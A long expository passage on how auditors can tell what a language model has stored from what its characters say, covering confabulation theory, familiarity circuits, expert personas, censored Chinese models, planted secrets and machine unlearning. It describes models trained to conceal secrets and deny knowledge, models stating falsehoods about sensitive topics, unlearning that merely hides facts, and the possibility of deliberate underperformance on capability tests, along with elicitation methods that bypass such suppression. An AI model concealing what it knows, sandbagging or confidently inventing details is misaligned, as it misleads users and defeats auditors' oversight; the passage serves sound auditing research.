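As with the botanist's birthday, a leaked detail that is specific, correct and absent from the context is good evidence that the network has stored it, even if the character has just denied knowing it. In most of the cases above, the model answered correctly when asked what the character could know, so a leak doesn't prove that the network had lost track of which character it was playing. A leak is also a poor guide to how the network would handle the next fact, as the effects of layout show.

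Silence is harder to interpret, because it reveals less when the network simulates ignorance well. Suppose that a network's ignorant characters leak 70% of the facts it has stored and none of those it hasn't. Silence then has a probability of 0.3 if the network has stored the fact and 1 if it hasn't, so an auditor who initially put the probability that the fact was stored at 0.5 should lower it to about 0.23. If the characters leak only 1%, the probabilities of silence are 0.99 and 1, and the auditor's estimate stays at about 0.5. GPT-6 Sol is an extreme case, because its characters said almost nothing about sentences that the model could translate almost perfectly.

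A low leak rate can also come from inability. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech was 13.9 points for the smallest model (0.8 billion weights) and 82.7 points for the 9-billion-weight model. The smallest model more likely understood less of the foreign sentence than had better discipline. Tests of dangerous or valuable abilities have the same ambiguity, since a low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks the ability or is deliberately underperforming.

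An auditor can resolve some of this ambiguity by changing the speaker. A simulated Shakespeare should say nothing about Beth Harmon's chess teacher, so the auditor can instead ask the model to play Beth Harmon, who would know his name.

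## Expert characters and invented details

Changing the speaker from Shakespeare to Beth Harmon solves one problem but creates another, because a character who should know the answer will often give one even if the network hasn't stored it. A simulated cardiologist can state a dose, a percentage and a reference with equal confidence, and any of them may be made up.

The form of the text explains much of this. The clinical guidelines in a network's training data are similar in structure and tone but differ in their details. After the words "a starting dose of", almost all the probability falls on numbers, because in medical writing a number nearly always comes next. If the network has stored the dose, most of that probability goes to the right number. If it hasn't, the probability is spread over doses that are common for drugs in general, and the network still outputs one of them. The reader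 sees the same kind of sentence in both cases. The network could realistically have said "I don't know" at the start of the reply, but it is very unlikely to do so halfway through the sentence about the dose.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different, plausible computer science title and a year, and every title and year was wrong. Scattered answers like these are a sign that a model may be inventing details, and semantic entropy measures this scatter by how much the meaning of repeated answers varies.

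### Facts that appear once in training

A network learns the form of an expert answer from patterns that recur across millions of documents, but many of the details follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, for example, so the network can learn the birthday only from a text that states it. Kalai and colleagues calculate how many errors a base model must make about such arbitrary facts, even if its training data contain no mistakes.

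They start with an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Mix true birthday statements with an equal number of random false ones, and count the network as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. A well-calibrated network that wrote only true statements would do well on this test, so poor judgement implies errors in writing:

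error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The fraction is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often accepted statements occur in the network's output and how often they occur in real text. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because a simple rescaling of the probabilities would remove any gap and improve the network's predictions. If the network has no information about the birthdays, it can only guess which are right, so its misjudgement rate is about one half and nearly every birthday it writes must be wrong.

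The next result depends on the *singleton rate*, sr, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the data. For arbitrary facts and N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point. So if the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, a well-calibrated base model will give a false birthday at least about 19% of the time, provided the questions cover the same mix of people as the training data.

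The connection between single appearances and errors comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample leaves out. If a fifth of a naturalist's bird sightings are of species she has seen only once, the next bird she sees has roughly a one-in-five chance of being a species new to her. Similarly, a singleton rate of 20% suggests that about one question in five will be about a person whose birthday never appeared in training. A calibrated base model writes dates about as often as real text does, so it gives dates for these people too, and those dates are almost always wrong.

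A network can learn a fact from a single mention, so an obscure fact may still be in its weights. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can bring its error rate down to about the singleton rate, which requires it to correctly answer questions about facts it has seen only once.

The result also doesn't make confabulation inevitable. A program that answered from a fixed table and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never confabulate, although it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text. Post-training could push a network towards that behaviour, so we need a separate argument to explain why chatbots still invent details.

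### Why a guess at 20% pays

Kalai and colleagues blame invented details on the way developers score their models. Under right/wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Suppose a model is 20% sure of its best answer to each of 1,000 questions. If it guesses, it scores about 200 points and makes about 800 false statements. If it always says "I don't know", it scores zero. Even at 1% confidence, guessing scores higher on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth may give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer containing an invented detail.

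They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The model that is 20% sure then faces these choices:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
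|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right/wrong grading) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | 0 |

A small penalty would be enough to change the best choice, since a model that is 20% confident breaks even when a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point.

This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much of any model's confabulation comes from the grading. Post-training evidently leaves some ability to decline to answer, because GPT-4o abstained on more than half of its questions when Kumaran and colleagues advised it to play safe. Asking for a specialist's opinion probably makes a model less likely to abstain, since the request suggests that the user expects an answer.

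### Familiar names and the default denial

A network needs some internal signal that separates what it has stored from what it hasn't if it is to admit ignorance at the right moments. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in two small versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few components drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers call these components *features* and interpret each one by looking at the texts in which it is active.

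Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active almost exclusively on one class, for all four kinds of name. The features that best separated the classes were in the middle layers. One responded to known names such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and another responded to unknown names such as the invented *20 Angry Men*. On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown names were active more often and those for known names less often, as expected.

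The researchers then manipulated these features in the chat version of the smaller model, using 100 questions about unknown names. Amplifying the unknown-name feature made the model say it lacked information almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made such replies much rarer. Amplifying the known-name feature led the model to make up facts about a player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously said it couldn't identify. The features came from the base model, so post-training had apparently connected an existing signal of familiarity to the assistant's denials. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The amplification was also strong, at about twice the size of the activations.

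*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. When researchers presented the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant the same thing, it apologised and said that it couldn't find a record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default whenever the text has the form of a conversation between a user and an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. A name like Michael Jordan activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model replies "Basketball".

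If this account is right, artificially activating the known-answer features should make the assistant invent an answer about which sport Batkin plays. It did, and the answers included chess. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan question sometimes produced uncertain replies such as "Underspecified".

The circuit misfires when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the assistant named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Asked the same about the less famous Josh Batson, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the assistant decline to name a paper. Most likely, the network recognised Karpathy's name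 and this switched off the default denial, even though the network had no reliable answer.

The researchers acknowledge that they had to intervene strongly and that their circuit is only part of the mechanism. For instance, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to stop the model from answering the Jordan question. These are also case studies of older models, but they suggest that an auditor should be most suspicious of fluent answers about minor details of well-known subjects. A familiar name can stop the model from saying it doesn't know, even though the training data may rarely or never mention the detail.

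### Accuracy under an expert persona

Many users start a request with a *persona* prompt such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", hoping for better answers. The prompt might bring out stored knowledge that a plain question would not. It might only change the style of the answer, or make the character less willing to say "I don't know". The answers could sound equally expert in all three cases, so researchers need a different measure for each effect. The best test of whether the prompt brings out knowledge is accuracy on questions with known answers.

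Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on open-weight models from four families, using 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Compared with giving no role, most roles made no significant difference, some made the answers worse, and none did significantly better. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than roles that didn't. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight raised accuracy considerably, but the researchers couldn't reliably predict the best role. With 162 attempts at each question, some roles will pick the right option by chance, so the hindsight result is weak evidence of hidden expertise.

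*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. It tested nine open-weight models on 21,575 questions across 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did best. When it played an expert in a moderately narrow field, such as ancient history, it improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Gemma 2 27B did badly with very narrow experts, getting worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Adding irrelevant details about the character, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case, so a change in score after a persona prompt isn't necessarily due to the expertise it mentions.

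More recently, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas consistently lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest that the description makes the network focus on following instructions at the expense of recall, but they didn't test this directly. In one example, Mistral 7B had to give the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. As a mathematics expert, it miscounted the outcomes, though its correct answer shows that it could solve the problem.

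*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also cites *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle gives its conclusion that "Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy".

These studies may disagree because they used different models, tasks and wording. Hu and colleagues used model-generated persona descriptions, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues mostly used a single line. Across the studies, an expert persona sometimes brings out a little more of the network's stored knowledge and sometimes a little less, so an auditor has no good reason to trust an answer more just because the character is called an expert. Most of the accuracy tests used small or older models, and the newest models may behave differently.

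### Depth, tone and the missing "I don't know"

The effects on style are larger and more consistent. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5. A simple expert prompt left accuracy at about 4.05, raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82, and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. When software picked a more detailed role to suit each question, depth rose to 3.92, clarity fell to 4.55, and accuracy fell slightly to 4.01. The simulated experts that Xu and colleagues tested also became more confident but not more accurate.

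A change of style can also add new content. Ji and colleagues took requests from real chat logs and gave each one to eight models, with and without the role the user had assigned. One user wanted Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Adding only the words "as a data scientist" changed the answer from a generic outline to one with specific methods and warnings about giving fluids to patients with brain injuries, and its score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. If the warnings are correct, the model had stored information that it used only when given the role. We can't tell from the study how often this happens, because whether scores for factual correctness rose or fell depended on which model judged the answers.

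Across all the requests, expert depth rose by 8 to 20 percentage points of the scale in six of the eight models and barely changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. Every model became worse at following explicit instructions, such as a required number of sentences. Six of the eight also added more unsupported details, but the changes were at most 2.5 points and were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for answer length. The expert characters may therefore invent more mainly because they write more. Of the 321 failures the researchers sorted from one model, a third were unsupported statistics and a quarter were names of people, institutions or similar entities. Nobody checked these details against outside sources, so some may have been true.

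Unsupported details can also accumulate over a conversation. In all four Qwen models, the score for avoiding them fell by 7 to 8 points between the first and second turns and never fully recovered. This is partly because each score covered the whole conversation up to that turn, so early inventions kept counting. But an invented statistic also stays in the context, and the character can repeat it in later replies.

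In medicine, an expert persona may change a model's caution as well as the depth of its answers. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) reports that medical personas led models to take more risk in clinical decisions in some contexts and less in others, and that a more strongly medical persona was not always safer.

None of these measures counts how often an expert says "I don't know", so whether expertise suppresses denials remains largely untested. The nearest evidence comes from a character with little expertise. Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The character said that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. With no role, or as a graduate student, the model correctly answered 3√3. Tracing the network's features suggested that the preschool role had strengthened the path leading to "I don't know".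 Another feature, for hard problems, was active in both roles but didn't produce a denial by itself. An expert role could plausibly weaken the same path, but this is a preliminary note about essentially one question.

If an expert character always answers, a reader who can't check its details has less evidence of what the network knows. The assistant in the earlier table gave some answer to 90% of questions when the network had stored the fact and to 40% when it hadn't, so getting an answer from it has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. For an expert character that always answers, the ratio is 1, so getting a dose from it is no evidence that the network has stored one.

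Auditors could measure this effect by asking the assistant and the expert character about drugs that don't exist and counting how often each says it doesn't recognise the name.

### A truthful reviewer of a film that does not exist

An early version of ChatGPT wrote reviews of invented films in the voices of truthful characters, which raises a similar question about how literally to take the idea that a network simulates its characters. Suppose a user asks for a review of *The Giant That Came to Tea*, a film that was never made, by Spock, the scrupulously honest science officer of *Star Trek*. If the network worked out what Spock would do, its Spock would say that he had never heard of the film.

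Patterns in online text predict this behaviour better. People who haven't seen a film seldom reply to a question about it, so nearly all the answers come from people who have. Questions about films that don't exist are rare too. A network trained on such text will tend to continue a request for a review with a review, whoever the reviewer is. Similarly, ChatGPT didn't make up details when asked about one invented website, but did when asked to compare it with another invented site, perhaps because online comparisons nearly always involve two real things.

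One reply is that the network is still simulating people and situations, but its sample is skewed towards those in which the speaker has an answer. Another is that it simulates Spock in a world where the film exists. Spock is fictional, so there is no obvious reason his world should contain only the films in ours. A user who asks Spock for a review is also asking for fiction, and making up a plot is a reasonable way to comply.

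I find these replies coherent but too easy. Almost any output fits a simulation of some world, as one defender of the idea concedes, so the idea can be tested only if its supporters say beforehand which world the network will simulate. They could predict, for example, that Spock will stop reviewing the film once the prompt says that his ship's library has no record of it.

On either account, Spock's honesty is no evidence that the film exists or that the network has stored anything about it. His review also doesn't show that the network represented the film as real. Gemma 2 has a feature that marks *20 Angry Men* as unfamiliar, and if ChatGPT had a similar one, it could have been active while Spock praised the acting. An auditor could look for such a signal in the activations, or ask the assistant whether the film exists in a new conversation without Spock.

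## Facts the assistant denies and other characters state

With the invented film, an auditor could check Spock's review by asking the assistant. Sometimes the assistant is the character who needs checking. A developer can train an assistant to avoid a subject or to give an approved version of it, and other speakers may still state what the assistant denies. (An assistant may also deny a recent event simply because its training data ended too early, which is a different problem.)

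Post-training changes a model's weights only as far as needed to make the assistant's replies score better. If raters penalise the assistant for describing a massacre, training makes that description less probable in the assistant's lines. Training does not reward removing the description from everything else the model can write, and once the assistant's replies score well, there is little pressure for further change. The lines of a historian or eyewitness character may therefore stay much as they were. They may also change, because the same weights produce every character's lines, and only experiments can show how far the effect spreads.

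Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models the birth cities of invented people, then trained them to stop giving the cities. In one version, only the last layer could change, so the layers below it compute exactly the same activations as before and still encode whatever they had encoded about the cities. Yet the models gave the right city at most 15% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing among the 12 possible cities.

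### Censored models as a test case

Open-weight models from Chinese developers behave similarly outside the laboratory. They often refuse to answer, change the subject or state falsehoods when asked about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, the Falun Gong movement or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They occasionally answer correctly, which suggests they have stored at least some of the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses these models to test methods of drawing out the facts.

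GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions, 80 on each of 12 sensitive topics. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 for misinformation to 100 for a correct answer, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, taking between two and ten from each topic. They used ten of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

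Refusals score 50, and questions the model usually answers falsely average much less, so the selection favours falsehoods over refusals. Unlike refusals, partly false answers often contain some correct facts, so the default assistant starts from a fairly high baseline. Qwen3-32B's responses mentioned 44.9% of the reference facts on average, 36.6% of responses contradicted at least one, and only 6.4% were refusals. Choosing questions the model always refuses would have given a much lower baseline, but the researchers expected that disabling refusals would then have been enough to get most of the answers. These figures cover only the selected questions, so they can't show how often the model states falsehoods about Chinese politics in general.

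The reference facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model of similar ability, which answered each question 20 times. Other models split the answers into single claims and checked them, and a claim had to appear in at least three of the 20 answers. More than 1,500 facts remained. For a question about what led to the detention of the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008, the listed facts include that he was a main drafter of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms, and that the manifesto was inspired by Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. A few items for other questions are closer to judgements, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion after a police operation in a Hong Kong metro station. Since models did both the extracting and the checking, any errors they share remain in the list.

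Each method produced ten responses per question. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, labeled refusals, scored the other responses for honesty from 0 to 100, and marked each reference fact as mentioned, contradicted or absent. The researchers report averages for single responses and also pooled results, in which a fact counts as mentioned if more of the ten responses state it than contradict it.

### An "unbiased" speaker

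In one test the model continued a plain text instead of writing an assistant's reply in a chat. The next speaker in the text was an AI described as unbiased. The table gives the pooled results.

| Model | Default assistant: facts mentioned | Contradicted | "Unbiased" speaker: facts mentioned | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 22.2% | 85.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 43.8% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
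| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 24.8% | 86.7% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 32.2% | 80.5% | 7.2% |

GPT-4.1 mini, the source of the reference facts, mentioned 97.8% of them and contradicted 0.8%. Judging DeepSeek-R1 only by its assistant character would suggest that it knows about a quarter of the facts, although another character could state seven eighths of them.

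These completions were notably longer than those from similar methods, which partly explains why they mentioned more facts. They also contradicted fewer facts, which length can't explain because longer texts have more room for error. The share of single responses that contradicted a reference fact fell from 36.6% to 16.9% in Qwen3-32B and from 37.6% to 5.6% in DeepSeek-R1. The completions often included falsehoods, but presented them as what a censored system would say. The network could evidently write both the true and false versions and match each to its speaker.

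We can't attribute the whole effect to the word "unbiased", because the text also dropped the chat format and contrasted the new speaker with a censored one. Changing the speaker helps only if the new speaker has a reason to state the fact and enough space to do so. When Casademunt and colleagues had the Qwen3 models write the user's lines, the share of facts mentioned fell below the baseline, to 53.6% for the larger model and 18.4% for the smaller. The smaller model wrote very short lines, while the larger one usually finished the user's line and then answered it with the censored version.

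When told to be truthful, the smaller model mentioned 26.9% of the facts, almost the same as its baseline, and its refusals rose from 17.6% to 35.4%. Putting examples of earlier questions and truthful answers into the context worked better, and the larger model then mentioned 85.9% of the facts and the smaller model 49.7%. But examples of unrelated chat also helped noticeably, so much of the gain may come from disrupting the censorship rather than from encouraging honesty. The smaller model did best, at 73.2%, after fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) on examples of honesty unrelated to China.

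No method removed all the falsehoods. After the honesty fine-tuning, the smaller model still contradicted 20.2% of the facts across its ten responses, and 37.0% of its single responses contradicted at least one fact. Some of the censorship may have survived. The network may also have learned the official version from its training texts, in which case even a sincere character would repeat it. Or it may never have stored the fact, and the answer was a guess. The results can't separate these explanations, so 73.2% isn't an estimate of everything the network knows.

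A model's preference for the truth may also vary within one topic. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) directly compares the probabilities of true and false statements, without asking a character, for 31 facts on eight subjects that are sensitive in China. An 8-billion-parameter model favoured the true statement that the government sent soldiers against protesters in 1989, by a margin of 18.0. But it favoured, by 17.6, a false alternative to the statement that China censors discussion of the massacre. An auditor therefore can't generalise from one fact about an event to the next. Because the two facts differ, the comparison doesn't show that sharper wording alone reverses the preference.

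### A model that flags its own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also showed the Qwen3 models their own answers and asked whether those answers were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. When the question presented the answer as another model's work, Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of the untruthful answers and 8.3% of the truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 86.3%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. The smaller Qwen3 model reached 83.2%, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1 mini.

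Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of untruthful answers and 8.3% of truthful ones, so a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of about 9.7. If an auditor starts with even odds that an answer is untruthful, the flag raises the probability to about 0.91. The smaller model flagged 95.5% of its untruthful answers but also 29.0% of its truthful ones, so its likelihood ratio is 3.3.

The results changed when the researchers asked the assistant, in the same conversation, whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased. The smaller model admitted a fault after only 20.5% of its untruthful answers and after 51.6% of its truthful ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.4, so an admission was evidence that the answer had been true. The two tests used the same weights and answers, but differed in the wording of the question and in whether the assistant was judging itself or someone else. This model gave few truthful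 answers, so its rates for them are uncertain, but the difference between the tests on untruthful answers is very large.

A model could flag an answer as false without knowing the right one. It might be reacting to the style of official-sounding prose, especially when the question also asks about bias and evasion. The task was also easier because the researchers excluded answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed. A flag is therefore good evidence that something in the network distinguishes these answers from honest ones, but weaker evidence that the network has stored the particular fact the answer left out.

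### Secrets that researchers planted

Nobody can be certain what a censored model has stored. Cywiński and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on secrets they chose. Besides the assistant that used its user's gender but denied knowing it, they trained two other kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never says it. The other follows a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing what it says. To confirm that the hint-giving model had learned its word, the researchers asked it to pick any word and give hints about it, and it kept picking the secret one.

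A smaller model then acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and the coded instruction when the secret-keeping model continued a prepared opening or wrote the user's next line. Both methods mostly failed on the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the success rate rose notably when the researchers asked for it in another language. So a network that has stored a word may not produce it for a new speaker, and the failure of one method is weak evidence that the information is missing.

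Searching the activations for the secret also improved the auditor's guesses, but less. A model asked directly for the secret can refuse without first retrieving it, so its activations during a denial may contain no trace of the secret stored in its weights.

The user's lines revealed the secret in these models but did worse than the baseline in the censored ones. This may be because the researchers' short training covered only the assistant, while a developer's much longer training may also affect other speakers. Tests on planted secrets may therefore overstate how well these techniques would work on a real product. Planting a secret can also distort a model's activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained two kinds of model on the secrets without mixing in enough ordinary conversation. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the methods that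 read them seem unrealistically effective.

The two kinds of test complement each other. When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know it is there and can count how often a method misses it. Tests on censored models show which methods work on concealment that nobody designed for the experiment. That concealment also came from training, however, and researchers have to infer what the model has stored from its output.

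### Facts that a network is supposed to have forgotten

*Machine unlearning* is training meant to make an already trained network behave as if it had never seen certain data. Developers would like to use it to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. If it works, the assistant's "I don't know" is also true of the network, but if it only hides the facts, the network still contains them, much like a censored model.

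Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal for facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Suppose that the true answer had been the other year and that everything else had gone the same way. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way:

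I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the weights after the original training, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate how much information about forgotten facts remains in a real network's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a test. They split the forgotten facts into five groups, retrained the model on four of them, and asked it about the fifth. The facts were largely independent, so learning the year of one event shouldn't help with the year of another. If the model then answers correctly about the fifth group, those facts were probably still in the weights, and the retraining only undid a general tendency to withhold them.

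Researchers tried three unlearning methods on Meta's Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to be less likely to produce the text of the facts, one disrupts the activations that such text produces, and one trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in pre-training, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. For invented people's birth years, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning, the retrained models recovered less than 35% after two of the three methods. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, which is another reason for caution about planted secrets.

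Failing to recover a fact from a network doesn't prove that the fact was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that if the hidden facts were each stored in a different place, retraining on some of them might not recover the others.

Unlearning may suppress the form of an answer more than its content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested a model that had been made to unlearn facts about fictitious authors, including their names. Given the usual opening of the answer sentence, without the name, the model completed it with the forgotten name about 90% of the time. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) likewise reports that small changes near the network's output can ruin a model's test scores while leaving its internal features intact.

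A model that behaves exactly as if it lacks some knowledge may still retain it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable, on Korean text as well as English. When they later taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the formerly bilingual model's advantage came from something it had retained from its earlier training. The randomly initialised network also shows that real removal is possible, though it requires training a new network. These experiments concern skills (a language and, in another version,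 arithmetic), and single facts may behave differently.

Kaleem compared unlearned models with models that had never learned the facts, using 48 invented people. The outputs barely distinguished the never-taught models from the ones with frozen lower layers (AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58), but linear probes and other internal tests did distinguish them (0.65 to 1.00). The same tests gave conflicting results for standard unlearning methods. For one method on a small Qwen3 model, probes found no more information about the cities than in a never-taught model (0.50 to 0.54). Yet after retraining on half of the forgotten people, the model improved on the other half far more than a never-taught model did (0.82), so finding nothing with a probe is weak evidence that a fact is gone.

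The unlearned models' outputs also suggest that they kept information about the facts they were trained to forget. A network that has never learned where someone was born should not make the true city especially improbable. In the never-taught Qwen3 model, the average natural logarithm of the true city's probability was −11.4. In the models with frozen lower layers it was about −70, and every unlearned model showed the same pattern to some degree. General damage from the training caused part of the drop, but the probability fell further for the forgotten people than for people no model had ever learned about. The models could make the true city this improbable only by using information about it. The test needs a comparable never-taught model, which an auditor seldom has, and Kaleem's two models have fewer than 600 million weights each.

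### Revealing, inventing or teaching

A new character may state what the assistant denies even if the network didn't already know it. The character may be making it up, as Spock did, or the researchers may have taught the network the fact they claim to have revealed.

When only the speaker or the context changes, the model's weights stay frozen, so a researcher only has to check that the text contains no answers to rule out having taught them to the model. Casademunt and colleagues wrote openings for individual questions that rephrased the question without adding information. Their examples of truthful answers came from a general quiz, and the censored model wrote the answers.

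Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the content of the training examples matters. In the examples that brought the smaller Qwen3 model to 73.2%, a model was asked whether its previous reply had been honest, on subjects such as preparing for a language exam. Qwen3-32B, itself a censored Chinese model, generated these examples, and they could hardly have taught the smaller model about Charter 77. There is some doubt about what fine-tuning changes, because training on Alpaca, a standard set of chat examples, also made the answers more truthful, but training on the same questions with answers by DeepSeek did not. The researchers suggest that the original Alpaca answers may have passed on non-Chinese values. That might change which version of events a model tends to give, but it can't supply details that the examples never mention.

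The natural control for retraining is a network that never had the information. Deeb and Roger applied the same procedure to a model that had never been trained on the invented birth years, and it reached at most 31.2% on the held-out questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The retraining therefore taught it almost nothing about those birth years. No such network exists for the facts from pre-training, so the interpretation of the 88% figure depends on those facts being independent. They may not be entirely independent, since someone with a general sense of history can sometimes narrow down the year of an event.

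*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) applies a stricter version of this control to small chess models. Some had learned to respond when their king was in check and then unlearned it, while others had never been taught to. The researchers trained both groups further without giving them any moves to learn for positions in check, so this training can't have taught the skill. Within 12 steps, the models that had unlearned the skill by one common method scored between 0.81 and 0.91 on a measure of it, while the never-taught models' scores changed by less than 0.03. This result again concerns a skill rather than a fact.

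Researchers can also recover some forgotten facts without retraining the model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) worked out how unlearning shifts a network's activations, using different authors from those the model had been made to forget. Adjusting the activations accordingly brought back some of the forgotten facts, which the adjustment itself could not have contained.

Ruling out that a character invented its answer requires a different control, and the planted secrets provide the cleanest one. Cywiński and colleagues trained some models to assume the user was female and others to assume the user was male, then averaged the results. The two groups are paired like Zhang's scenes, but they differ in their weights. A character who always said "female" would be right only half the time, so the success rates above 90% show that the answer depended on what each model had learned. Building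 the same control for a fact learned in pre-training would require repeating the pre-training.

Casademunt and colleagues had no twins, so they rely on matches between the new speaker's statements and the reference list. A match on a detail like Charter 77 is strong evidence that the model knows it, but a match on an easily guessed claim, such as that the police used force against protesters, is much weaker evidence. The fact counts also miss invented claims that contradict nothing on the list, although the overall honesty score should catch some of them. A speaker cast as the opposite of a censored AI may tend to confirm any accusation, true or false. Asking about crackdowns that never happened would test this.

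## Stated cutoff dates and stated makers

Assistants are often wrong about when their knowledge ends and who made them, and the dates they give can be off by years. People may ask for the date when an assistant says it has never heard of an event, to find out whether it is withholding what it knows or its training data ended before the event happened. They may ask who made it when they suspect that a company has put its own name on someone else's model.

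Three dates are easy to confuse. The *declared cutoff* is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. The *self-reported cutoff* is the date the assistant gives for it. The *measured cutoff* is the date after which the network does much worse on questions about dated facts.

### Where the answers come from

During pre-training, the network processes passages of text with no indication of which is the most recent. The people who wrote them couldn't know when a developer would stop collecting text or what it would call the resulting model. The assistant's answers about its cutoff and its maker therefore usually come from a source other than the pre-training text.

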